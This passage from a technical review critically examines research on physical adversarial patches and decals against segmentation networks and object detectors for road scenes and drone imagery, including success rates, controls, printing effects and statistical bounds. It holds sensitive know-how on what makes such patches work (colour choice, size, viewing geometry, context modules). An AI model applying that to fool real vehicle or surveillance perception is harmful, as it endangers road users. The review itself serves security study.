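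There is some indirect evidence, however, that patches lose some of their effect in the real world. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector for the unusually strong activations that their patches tend to cause. It takes the strongest activation at each position in one layer, scales it relative to activations from clean images, and adds up the extreme values. With digital patches on BiSeNet, this score separated every attacked Cityscapes image from the clean ones. The researchers report that moving a patch into the real world reduces both the activations and the adversarial effect. For the poster test, they lowered the alarm threshold to a level that would wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. The detector then detected the poster in frames 22 and 24 of the approach but missed it in frame 18, where several areas already had wrong labels.

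Simple geometry accounts for much of the weakening with distance:

width in the image = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

For a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a poster 2 metres wide and 1 metre tall spans 400 by 200 pixels from 10 metres away and 80 by 40 pixels from 50 metres. The digital patch was 400 pixels wide, so the poster appears at its intended size from 10 metres. If the optimisation varied the patch's size between 80% and 120%, as it did on Cityscapes, those sizes correspond to distances from about 12.5 down to 8.3 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.3 seconds.

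The Pisa group says in its main paper that the poster's limited effect calls the practical relevance of such attacks into question. In the supplementary material, however, the group says that the attack could be a real threat, since the poster was smaller than the billboards that may legally stand beside a road. A larger poster would help the attacker, because a billboard 7.5 metres wide looks as wide from 37.5 metres as the 2-metre poster does from 10. But the simulated billboards were that large, and most of them had little effect on the average score. The main paper's interpretation therefore fits the results better, at least for these networks, although it rests on one poster, one target network and a few frames.

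The researchers say they did not do more because they needed a street corner that the network segmented well and that had no moving traffic, large rigid prints are expensive, and the weather changes during the day.

### A cylinder on a table

The other printed result comes from a much simpler scene. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small segmentation network on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In a digital test on 100 of these pictures, they optimised a patch for each picture to change the class or outline of an object, and 95% of the output pixels changed as intended.

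They then photographed real objects in ten arrangements from ten angles each. The network had not been trained on real photographs, but it labelled the objects correctly, apart from some noise in the background. For the printed test, they optimised a patch on generated pictures of one arrangement, varying the viewpoint, distance and light. They also averaged each patch pixel with its neighbours, which gave more consistent results. The printed patch made the network label a real blue cylinder as a cube when it was attached to the cylinder.

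This shows that a patch optimised entirely on generated pictures can produce a chosen label through a real camera, but not how often. Kontár and Horváth give one example and no success rate, and they say a more thorough study is needed. They also report no control. Because the network was trained on plain, simple objects, an ordinary sticker might also have made it mislabel the object, although perhaps not as a cube.

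The patch was also on the object it had to disguise, whereas a billboard has to change the labels of things beside it. Kontár and Horváth did change the labels of 7,461 pixels in a digital Cityscapes photograph with a patch of 2 × 2 pixels on a parked car's headlamp. With the focal length assumed above, that patch would be a sticker about a centimetre wide seen from 10 metres. It would work only if the camera reproduced those four pixels almost exactly.

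### A wall that looks like road

In *Adversarial Wall* (2022), Suryanto, Larasati and colleagues optimised a repeating texture to make a segmentation network label a whole wall as road. They attacked MaX-DeepLab, trained on Cityscapes, using images of the wall rendered in Unreal Engine at every 10 degrees of rotation and every 5 metres of distance. They scored the attack by the share of wall pixels that the network labelled as road.

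The texture succeeded on 74% of wall pixels when software projected it onto the images, and on 62% when Unreal Engine rendered it as part of the scene. The second setting is a simulation, although Suryanto and colleagues call it physical, and they did not print the texture. If normal walls are never labelled as road, the texture kept 62/74, or 84%, of its effect in the second setting. Their sample images show normal walls labelled correctly, but they report no error rate for normal walls.

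That is roughly twice what BiSeNet's EOT patch kept in its best scene. But the wall texture covers the entire object and is scored on those same pixels, while Nesti and colleagues optimised their patches to change labels outside the patch. An attack seems to lose much less of its effect in rendering when the attacker can repaint the target than when they have to use a nearby billboard. The cylinder test also fits this pattern, but one example is weak evidence.

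### A patch that works from far away

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) appears to contradict the finding that the effect stays near the patch. It describes a patch that changes the label of a chosen region elsewhere in the image, for example so that a piece of pavement appears in the middle of a road. The attacker picks the region and its new class, and the optimisation ignores the rest of the label map. The optimisation often failed to converge with the patch placed at random over the whole image from the start, so Mirsky began with a small range of positions and widened it one pixel at a time.

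Mirsky tested the attack on 37 networks trained on CamVid, another collection of street images. For the four classes that worked best, the patch changed the target region up to 93% of the time on average, depending on the network. Part of the reported motive for the attack is that a sticker on a nearby billboard attracts less suspicion than one on a stop sign.

The 93% is a digital result, and no printer could reproduce the patches behind it. The journal version, *IPatch* (2023), states that the study did not clip pixel values to realistic bounds, because its aim was to learn how far a patch's influence can reach. The optimisation could therefore use values darker than black or brighter than white. A printer would have to replace these with printable colours, and the effect on the attack is unknown. Nesti and colleagues kept every colour within the valid range, which may explain part of the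 disagreement. Their goal also differed, since they tried to spoil the whole map while Mirsky concentrated on one small region.

PSPNet was the least susceptible architecture in Mirsky's tests but the most vulnerable in the Pisa group's. The two studies used networks trained on different data and attacks with different aims, so neither ranking is much evidence of how vulnerable PSPNet is in general.

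### Printed tests since 2025

A search for newer work found no printed test from 2025 or 2026 that scores a segmentation network's labels, but the search was too small to rule one out. The printed tests it did find use object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues switched to a detector for their printed decals. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested patches in two stages, first by printing attacked images and photographing them, then by placing printed patches in real scenes. It reports that the patches kept a high success rate in both stages.

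That result is much better for the attacker than the one from the poster in Pisa, but it can't replace a segmentation test, because a detector fails when it misses or misnames an object, while a segmentation network can mislabel the area around a poster and still label the rest of the street correctly.

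## How do the printer's colours, distance and viewing angle change the result?

The most detailed measurements of these effects on segmentation come from the September 2026 preprint by Shrestha and colleagues, who designed a decal to hide a vehicle from a drone's camera. They simulated their results on colour, height and viewing angle, and used printed decals only in their detector test.

### Ten vehicles in a simulated city

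Shrestha and colleagues rendered a city in Unreal Engine with ten target vehicles, from hatchbacks to a box truck. They optimised the decals on seven vehicles and tested them on the other three, the box truck and two pickups. The test set has 2,534 views of these three, from heights of 19 to 63 metres and at nadir angles (measured from straight down) of 0° to 70°. The renders cover three times of day, always in clear weather.

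The attacker used the gradients of the segmentation network SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet to optimise each decal against both at once, using only views within 8° of vertical. As a control, the researchers pasted the ordinary cargo design onto the same vehicles at the same size. They repeated the main optimisations with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

Three test vehicles are very few, even with 2,534 views, because different views of the same vehicle are not independent evidence. Shrestha and colleagues therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling vehicles instead of views. Each resample draws three vehicles with replacement, so one in nine resamples (3 × (1/3)³) contains the same vehicle three times. A 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on each of the three vehicles, so a wide interval is weak evidence that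 an effect is absent.

### Measured colours can strengthen the attack

The main comparison uses two decals that share all 17 recorded optimisation settings and differ only in their permitted colours. One could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours, and the other only the duller colours that Shrestha and colleagues had measured on their printed chart. In the first run, the decal with measured colours was more effective against all six segmentation networks that have a fixed list of classes, although the restriction to real ink might be expected to weaken the attack.

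With three seeds, measured colours clearly outperformed digital ones on three of the six networks. They raised the average success rate by 0.120 on DeepLabv3-R101, 0.041 on SegFormer-B0 and 0.005 on SegFormer-B2, and on each of these the worst run with measured colours beat the best run with digital ones. Measured colours also did better on average on two other networks, but the ranges overlapped. On the sixth, digital colours did very slightly better on average.

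The three gains are not equally strong evidence. DeepLabv3-R101 recognised the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 clean views, so its gain of 0.120 amounts to about 81 views. The gain on SegFormer-B2 amounts to about 11 views out of roughly 2,200. The statistical test is also weak because each set of colours had only three runs. Six runs can be divided equally between two sets of colours in 20 ways, and in two of these one set gets the three best runs and the other the three worst, so chance alone would produce a perfect separation one time in ten.

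The measured colours reduced the attack's success rate against CLIPSeg, a network that segments the objects named in a text prompt. The rate fell by 0.120 with the prompt "a car" and by 0.122 with "a parked car". It also fell slightly against two of the four detectors. A printer's colours can therefore help or hinder the attacker, depending on the network.

The simulation may favour the decal with digital colours, because a real printer would change those colours. The printed decal would then differ from the one the researchers optimised and tested, and its advantage against CLIPSeg might shrink or disappear.

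Duller colours may explain the gains by pushing the optimisation towards broad, simple shapes, which remain visible at a distance. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches, including one from a new run with the measured colours. They varied the palette's chroma, then the number of colours, and finally only the hues.

| Palette | Number of colours | Mean chroma | Success rate |
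|---|---|---|---|
| Measured colours | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Chroma halved | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| Chroma raised by half | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Chroma doubled, as far as the screen allows | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Fewer colours | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Fewer colours | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| More colours | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| More colours | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
| Random hues, first set | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
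| Random hues, second set | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues, third set | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

The results do not support that explanation. An eight-colour palette more vivid than the evenly spaced digital colours, which had a mean chroma of 54.6, did about as well as the measured palette. The number of colours made no consistent difference either.

Hue had the largest effect. For the last three rows, the researchers drew the hues at random but kept the number of colours the same and matched their lightness and chroma to the measured set. Success still ranged from 0.035 to 0.136, while repeated runs with the same palette typically differ by only about 0.02. The conversion to screen colours left small differences in chroma, but these cannot explain the range, because the weakest of the three palettes was closer in chroma to the measured set than the strongest was.

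The reason some hues work better than others is unknown. Shrestha and colleagues optimised each palette only once and warn that differences below about 0.04 could be chance. They used only one printer, and the gain may not hold for others, because another printer or vinyl might offer a worse set of hues. But a printer can produce far more than eight colours, and an attacker with enough time could try many sets of eight and keep the best.

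The camera and the light change the colours again after printing. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a study of patches against object detectors, photographed patches printed on standard paper and found them less saturated than the digital versions. It also found that their appearance depended heavily on the camera and the surroundings. Shrestha and colleagues measured their chart with a scanner, so a drone's camera might record the same inks differently.

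### What a printable decal gives up

The decal has four restrictions: printable colours, a blur that removes detail too fine for the camera, a smoothness penalty, and a limit on how far it may depart from the ordinary cargo design. On a patch 1.2 metres wide, the four together reduced the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 0.042 to 0.001. The number of values the optimisation could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378.

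This loss is consistent with the gain from measured colours, because both decals in the colour comparison already obeyed all four kinds of restriction. That experiment shows only that one set of colours can weaken the attack less than another. It is unclear which restriction weakens the attack most. Shrestha and colleagues added them one at a time, but used only 400 optimisation steps, too few for the less restricted patches to reach their full strength.

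The restrictions reduce success less on a larger decal. A decal 2 metres wide has 2.8 times the area of one 1.2 metres wide. Over the whole test set, the printable version at 2 metres succeeded in 0.127 of attackable views, against 0.265 for a patch with unrestricted pixels optimised without simulated print effects. The restrictions and print effects together therefore removed about half of the success at that size, compared with nearly all of it at 1.2 metres.

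Shrestha and colleagues also report that a plain grey square, 2 metres wide, succeeded in 0.082 of the attackable views. This greatly changes how impressive the decal looks:

net success against the cargo design = 0.127 − 0.001 = 0.126

net success against the grey square = 0.127 − 0.082 = 0.045

The cargo design is a very weak control here, probably because it helps the network recognise a vehicle. SegFormer-B0 misses much of the box truck's plain body in clean views. Adding the unoptimised cargo design to the roof raised the truck's IoU in 98% of views, by an average of 0.153. The grey square raised it by 0.085. The optimised decal also raised it, by 0.128, so an attacker would usually do better to leave this truck's roof bare.

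Subtracting the cargo design's result is still a fair way to measure what the optimisation added to its starting point. But a grey sheet achieved about two thirds of the decal's success rate, and someone who wants to hide a pickup could buy one instead.

### Height and viewing angle

The table shows the success rate of the printable 2-metre decal against SegFormer-B0. The rows for height include only views from almost directly overhead, so that changes in angle do not distort the comparison between heights.

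| View | Attackable views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° from vertical | 357 | 0.289 |
| 10–20° | 217 | 0.226 |
| 20–30° | 192 | 0.172 |
| 30–40° | 394 | 0.074 |
| 40–50° | 328 | 0.040 |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.009 |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0.000 |
| 19–30 m high, near vertical | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 0.036 |

The rate for the cargo design stayed close to zero at every height and angle, so the decline comes from the optimised pattern. The overall rate of 0.127 is an average over this mix of views. A drone camera pointed straight down from 25 metres would be much easier to fool, while one pointed across the street at a steep angle could hardly be fooled at all. The time of day mattered less, with rates of 0.174 in the morning, 0.118 at midday and 0.108 in the evening.

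Simple geometry explains part of the decline. At height h and nadir angle θ, the vehicle is h / cos θ away, which shrinks both sides of the decal in the image. The tilt shrinks one side further. For a square decal s metres wide and a camera with a focal length of f pixels, this gives approximately:

pixels covered = (f · s / h)² · cos³ θ

The simulated camera has a focal length of 711 pixels. From directly overhead, the decal is about 71 pixels wide at a height of 20 metres and 24 pixels wide at 60 metres. At 60° from vertical, it covers an eighth as many pixels as from overhead at the same height. The sides of the vehicle, which a roof decal does not cover, also come into view.

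The effect of height is harder to explain, because the decal and the vehicle shrink together and the decal keeps the same share of the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues point to lost detail, since each pixel averages more of the printed design as the camera rises. However, lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. They had blurred the design for a pixel size of 0.056 metres, which corresponds to a height of about 40 metres, so a camera between 30 and 40 metres should still record most of the detail left after the blur. Yet the success rate fell from 0.691 to 0.182 over that range. The samples are also small. The top row for height represents 47 successes in 68 views and the bottom row 2 in 55, and all the views come from three vehicles.

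The attack weakened with angle partly because the attacker optimised the decal using only views within 8° of vertical. A decal optimised over a wider range of angles might work at 40°, but it would probably be weaker from overhead.

Printed patches also tended to weaken with distance in a different task, person detection. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches meant to hide cut-out figures of people from a detector at ground level. The patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved away, but the detector also became worse at finding cut-outs with no patch or a random one. Each distance therefore needs a control, or a missed person far away may be counted as a success for the patch.

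### The photographs tested a detector

Shrestha and colleagues tested the print on model vehicles. As with the roadside poster, an object's width in the image depends on the ratio of its real width to its distance, so a 1/24-scale model photographed from 1/24 of the distance looks as large as the real vehicle. At that scale, a 2-metre decal seen from 40 metres becomes an 8.3-centimetre sticker seen from 1.67 metres. The scaling does not reproduce real paint, haze or the motion of a drone.

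The researchers applied the decal with measured colours to two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, indoors and on a driveway. Each pair shows a vehicle with and without the decal from the same camera position. They worked out the distances from the known length of each vehicle because they had wrongly assembled the printed frame of markers they had planned to use. Of the 24 pairs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres.

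The object detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, both with and without the decal, so the attack never succeeded. This is not direct evidence about segmentation. The researchers also ran a segmentation network on the clean photographs, but it located the vehicle well enough to attack in only 5 of the 24, and they rightly leave the attack's physical success rate against that network undefined.

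Segmentation was worse when the camera was closer. The clean IoU was between 0.49 and 0.81 at the furthest position, but 0.02 or less at the closest. The vehicles were still clearly recognisable, since the detector gave them a score of at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 clean photographs. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model vehicles filled too much of the frame up close, or that shiny die-cast metal differs too much from the rendered vehicles they trained the network on. A few trial photographs before the session would have revealed the problem.

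#### What can 21 failures rule out?

A run of failures does not prove that the attack never works. If the true success rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of no success in 21 pairs is (1 − p)²¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

Any success rate above 0.133 would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues use a simulated rate of 0.121 for comparison, which would give 21 failures in a row 6.7% of the time (0.879²¹). Because that is above the 5% limit, we cannot conclude from the photographs that the printed decal works less well than the simulated one. That conclusion would have required at least 24 failures in a row.

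It is also unclear which network produced the 0.121 in this comparison. Shrestha and colleagues call it the near-vertical rate, but it appears in none of their results tables. SegFormer-B0's rate is 0.289 within 10° of vertical. RetinaNet, which scored the photographs, has a rate of 0.051 over all views, and the ordinary cargo design alone reaches 0.034. If the printed decal succeeded 5.1% of the time, 21 failures in a row would happen about one time in three, so the photographs were too few to detect the attack reliably even if printing had not weakened it.

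The bound is also too tight, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. Photographs from the same pose are likely to give the same result. If they always do, there are only seven independent trials and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or 0.35.

One attack succeeded outside the simulated range. The three excluded pairs show one vehicle from the closest position, at a scaled height below 19 metres. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in two of the three clean photographs. In one of these two pairs, the decal lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the detection threshold of 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues report this pair but excluded it because of its height. Including the two pairs with a detection in the clean photograph gives one success in 23 and an upper bound of about 0.19 on the success rate.

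The success came at the closest range, where the simulated decal also worked best against SegFormer-B0. But the vehicle's score was only just above the threshold without the decal, and the pairs compare the decal with a bare vehicle. A print of the ordinary cargo design might have had the same effect.

The detector's confidence gives no clearer sign of an attack. Over the 21 pairs, it fell by an average of 0.024 when the decal was present, but by only 0.003 if one pose is excluded.

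### Printed patches above real cars

Other researchers have filmed full-size printed patches from above, but only against object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars. They filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The detector, YOLOv3, gives each box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. They divided the average score with the patch by the average without it, so a ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect.

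On the street, the ratios for roof patches were between 0.197 and 0.343, so the patches lowered the detector's confidence by roughly two thirds to four fifths. In the car park, the ratios for the three cars were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. Du and colleagues did not film a printed control. In their digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the scores in the car park by 51%. This is more than the 25% drop for the car with the weakest printed result, so the optimisation may not have contributed to the effect on that car.

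They also placed printed strips on the ground around the car. In the digital test, the strips lowered scores on the street by 81% and the roof patch lowered them by 71%. The roof patch worked better in print, with lower ratios for both cars. For a grey car parked in the sun, the ratio was 0.251 with the roof patch and 0.429 with the strips. For a white car, it was 0.285 with the roof patch and 0.748 with the strips. This resembles the difference between the billboard patches and the wall texture in simulated segmentation tests, where the pattern on the target itself kept more of its effect.

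Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reach the same conclusion about roofs and strips, but their printed results come from Du and colleagues' experiment. The table cites that work and gives the same ratios and numbers of video frames. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee's paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical effects, although Woo and Lee conclude that the patches still work when printed.

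In Woo and Lee's digital tests, adding a moderate smoothness penalty raised the average drop in objectness from 33% to about 80%, while a very heavy penalty gave a drop of 47%. This is another case in which a restriction intended for printing made a digital attack stronger. In all six comparisons, simulating rain, fog and snow during the optimisation made the patches less effective at lowering objectness but more effective at lowering average precision, which measures the detections themselves. Woo and Lee's conclusion that the simulated weather weakened the patches therefore holds for objectness but not for average precision.

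Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the clearest failure of printed patches in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They fixed patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep in the California desert, laid others on the ground, and filmed mostly from a drone at about 120 metres. They found no frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked as intended. The same kind of patch worked when they pasted it into images of the desert, and close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false detections.

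Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change in size explains their printed patch's result. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. They had optimised all but one of their patches without EOT, and had varied the size of the remaining one only between 50% and 200%. If their drone's camera had the same field of view as the one simulated by Shrestha and colleagues, the printed patch would have been about 11 pixels wide in the video, compared with 160 or 320 pixels during the optimisation. Du and colleagues filmed from a third to half of the height used by Hartnett and colleagues and had varied the size, rotation and colours of their patches during the optimisation, so the two printed results are compatible. Hartnett and colleagues never optimised a patch at less than 80 pixels across, so their result gives little indication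 of what a patch optimised for filming from 120 metres could do.

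## Why does segmentation behave differently from classification?

A classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, while the roadside poster in Pisa changed only the segmentation labels around it. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but in digital tests, too, a small patch can change a classifier's output yet seldom disrupts a whole label map. The networks explain part of this difference. The rest may come from how much a single patch has to do and how researchers score the attacks.

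### One label for the whole picture

Many classifiers end by averaging their features over all positions in the image, a step called global pooling, and compute the class scores from that average. The scores are weighted sums, so the result is the same as scoring each position separately and averaging the scores:

score of class k = (1/M) · Σ_m s_k(m)

Suppose a classifier adds up each class's scores over a grid of 49 positions. At 45 of them, "dog" scores 2 points higher than "goldfish". A patch makes "goldfish" score 30 points higher than "dog" at the other four. The classifier outputs "goldfish", because the total is 120 points in its favour against 90 for "dog", although the patch changed only 8% of the positions. A segmentation network with the same features would label four positions "goldfish" and the other 45 "dog".

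Sehwag observed the same process in a real classifier. He added noise to one part of a photograph of an Irish wolfhound, and the network classified the photograph as a goldfish. The features in the last convolutional layer changed only near the noise, but pooling turned that local change into a wrong label for the whole picture.

Sehwag next confined noise to parts of Cityscapes street scenes, once to the pixels of a car and once to an area on the back of a car, to imitate a poster. PSPNet mislabelled pixels only near the noise, and so did DeepLabV3+ in the poster test. These tests were digital too. He shows example pictures but doesn't count the changed labels or say how strong the masked noise was. Faint noise would probably change labels over a shorter distance than a patch with unrestricted colours.

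Because of pooling, a local disturbance is enough to fool a classifier. Each label in a segmentation network also depends on a large region of the input, so pooling doesn't explain why the disturbance stays local there.

### How much of the image influences one label?

In theory, the receptive field of the networks that Sehwag tested is about as large as their input of 713 × 713 pixels. In practice, most of those pixels have almost no influence on a given label. The effective receptive field is the part that matters, and he estimated its size as follows:

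1. Choose a few outputs in the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of each with respect to the input pixels.
2. Keep the pixels whose gradient is more than 10% of the largest one.
3. Find the centre of these pixels, average the distances of the 50 furthest from it, and double the result to get a diameter.

Averaged over 1,000 images, the receptive field's diameter was 222 pixels for the classifier ResNet-50, 353 for PSPNet and 344 for DeepLabV3+. The segmentation networks' fields were therefore more than 50% wider than the classifier's, when they should have been smaller if a small field kept the effect local. This surprised Sehwag, but he still attributes the local effect to limited receptive fields in his conclusion.

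Sehwag's explanation might still hold if the effect depends on the receptive field's size relative to the image. A 353-pixel field spans about half the width of a 713-pixel input. ResNet-50 usually takes images 224 pixels wide, and a 222-pixel field would span nearly all of that. This is a guess, because Sehwag does not report the classifier's input size.

The estimate is also rough. It depends on the 50 furthest pixels, so a few distant pixels can make a field look large even if nearly all the influence comes from nearby. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a patch can make a large change, such as turning a grey wall bright red.

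Receptive field size does not explain the difference between the two segmentation networks either. With noise over the whole image, PSPNet kept its original label on 3.43% of pixels and DeepLabV3+ on 22.3%, although their receptive fields were almost equal. Sehwag suggests that DeepLabV3+ is harder to fool because its gradient is large at only a few scattered pixels, but his evidence is a plot of three outputs for one image. The noise was also slightly stronger in the PSPNet test.

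### Influence from across the street

Segmentation networks often include modules that carry information across the image, because an object's surroundings help to identify it. PSPNet, for example, averages features over regions of several sizes, up to the entire image, and combines these averages with the local features at every position. An adversarial patch can therefore affect the labels of distant pixels.

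Nakka and Salzmann (2019) measured how far an attack's effect can spread by such routes in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They added noise only to static parts of a street scene, such as the road and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles as the nearest background class. They made new noise for each of 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 512 × 1024 pixels, and tested it digitally. The optimisation stopped once 90% of the target pixels had the wrong label, so 90% is the highest score in the table. The columns on the right show the results when the noise had to stay at least a certain distance from every moving object.

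| Network | Clean mIoU | 0 pixels away | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRNet | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, a fully convolutional network without a context module, was hardly affected by noise 50 pixels away. DANet, PSPNet and PSANet have the same ResNet backbone as FCN but add modules that pool features or link distant positions. Distant noise fooled them much more easily, so the added modules are the likely cause. DRNet, which widens its receptive field with dilated convolutions (filters that sample more widely spaced points), was more vulnerable than FCN but less vulnerable than the other three.

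The success rate falls with distance partly because the noise has less area. Keeping it 150 pixels from every vehicle in an image 512 pixels high leaves much less room for it, and the experiment does not separate the effect of area from that of distance. The success rate also depends on how the noise is limited. When Nakka and Salzmann limited the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel value, the success rate at 150 pixels fell from 23% to zero against PSPNet, but only from 47% to 44% against PSANet.

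They conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their scores on clean images only partly support this. DANet is 0.01 more accurate than FCN and DRNet is 0.02 less accurate, yet both were easier to fool than FCN from 50 pixels away. A network's use of context predicts these results better than its accuracy does.

An attacker could also choose where to put the noise. Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels, used a penalty to find the most effective blocks, and optimised the noise again only in those. When the noise was limited to 5% of the static area, it gave 44% of target pixels the chosen wrong label in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% in DRNet and 1% in FCN. They infer that a small sticker could make moving objects disappear from a network's output. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because the attack computed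 both the noise and its position for one known image.

Their test of universal patches is closer to an attack with a poster. They optimised one patch on 100 images to change as many labels as possible anywhere in the image, then tested it on 400 others. The patch was always at the centre of the frame. The table shows the percentage of all pixels that changed label.

| Network | Patch covers 1.0% of the image | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
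|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRNet | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

These percentages include pixels under the patch. With the largest patch, up to half of FCN's changed labels could lie under it, whereas at least 74 of PSPNet's 83 percentage points must come from outside it. PSPNet's results also help to reconcile this study with Sehwag's. A patch covering 1% of the image changed only 3% of PSPNet's labels, so noise on the back of one car might well have had only a local effect. A larger area can apparently make the same network fail almost everywhere.

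The Pisa group's digital tests fit this account, since PSPNet's score collapsed almost completely while the errors of the real-time networks ICNet and DDRNet stayed near the patch. However, real-time networks such as BiSeNet and DDRNet also use context, pooling features over large areas, but they have a separate branch that preserves fine local detail. That branch may keep corrupted pooled features from overriding the local detail at each pixel, although neither study tested this.

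### One patch for every scene

A patch that must work on many images cannot be tailored to the details of any one of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation in simulation, using their decals for hiding vehicles from a drone. Against SegFormer-B0, their printable decal mostly removed vehicle pixels that it covered. Over the whole test set, it removed 11.1% of vehicle pixels under the decal and 1.9% elsewhere. An ordinary sticker also hides what it covers, so they checked whether the optimisation was failing to do more.

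Changing the loss did not help. One alternative counted only the vehicle pixels outside the decal, so that covering the vehicle did not improve the loss. The share of those pixels removed stayed at 1.9%, and the success rate fell from 0.147 to 0.019. Another loss was designed to make every label in the frame wrong, as the Pisa group's patches do, and removed only 0.2% of vehicle pixels outside the decal.

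Shrestha and colleagues then kept the original loss and made the task easier. They optimised a separate patch for each of 24 overhead views of the two test pickups, with no random changes and no simulated printing. They compared these with universal patches optimised over 855 training views. All the patches were 2 metres wide.

| Patch | Success rate | Drop in IoU | Vehicle pixels removed under the patch | Vehicle pixels removed outside it |
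|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable colours | 0.417 | 0.195 | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, any colours | 0.583 | 0.296 | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One view, printable colours | 1.000 | 0.567 | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One view, any colours | 1.000 | 0.755 | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Both percentages appear to be shares of the whole vehicle, because an IoU drop of 0.755 would require losing nearly all its pixels. If so, the unrestricted patches made for one view removed about 95% of the vehicle, half of it outside the patch.

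The comparison between 47.0% and 6.5% is fairer than the one between 26.2% and 3.0%, because neither patch went through simulated printing. In the second comparison, which used printable colours, the universal patch had to withstand print effects and the single-view patches did not. Poor generalisation to new vehicles explains little of the gap. In a shorter run with unrestricted colours, a universal patch removed only 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside itself even on the views used to optimise it, and 2.2% on new ones.

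These results suggest that the architecture does not confine a patch's effect to the area it covers. SegFormer-B0 can miss almost a whole vehicle when the patch suits the exact view. However, every affected pixel was fairly close to the decal, because a five-metre vehicle is only about 90 pixels long at 0.056 metres per pixel. A billboard may have to change labels hundreds of pixels away, and this experiment does not show that it could.

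The test also covers only one network and two vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues call the single-view patches an upper bound rather than an attack, because an attacker would have to know the exact frame before printing. The Pisa group's targeted patches show a similar pattern in street scenes, where pairs made for one image did more damage than universal pairs.

Requiring one patch to work across many images explains the difference from classification only if it weakens attacks on segmentation more. It seems to weaken attacks on classifiers only a little. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) describes early work in which a patch fooled several ImageNet classifiers both digitally and in print. Pooling may explain this, because a patch that always adds strong evidence for one class can determine the predicted class whatever else is in the picture. In segmentation, the same evidence does not relabel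 the road beside the patch. The patch has to change how the network interprets nearby features, which differ from scene to scene.

PSPNet is an exception that supports this reasoning. A single patch ruined the network's labels across the Cityscapes validation set, perhaps because its pooled summary of the image affects the prediction at every pixel in every scene. A direct test would compare single-image and universal patches on a classifier and a segmentation network with the same backbone.

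### Scores that do not measure the same thing

Some of the apparent difference may come from the scoring. In the example with the dog and the goldfish, suppose printing weakens the patch's evidence by 20%. The classifier still outputs "goldfish", by 96 points to 90. If printing weakens the evidence by 30%, "goldfish" drops to 84 points, the classifier outputs "dog" again, and the destruction rate for this image jumps from 0 to 1. In the segmentation network, "goldfish" leads at each of the four positions under the patch by 24 points after the 20% loss and by 21 after the 30% loss, so all four labels stay wrong in both cases.

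A classifier's destruction rate therefore cannot be set beside a drop in mIoU. The two differ in several ways:

- **Which images count.** The destruction rate includes only images on which the digital attack succeeded. A drop in mIoU averages over all images, including those on which the attack never worked.
- **What counts as damage.** A classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas mIoU also changes when an object loses part of its outline.
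- **What a high value means.** A high destruction rate means that the attack failed after capture, while a large drop in mIoU means that it worked.

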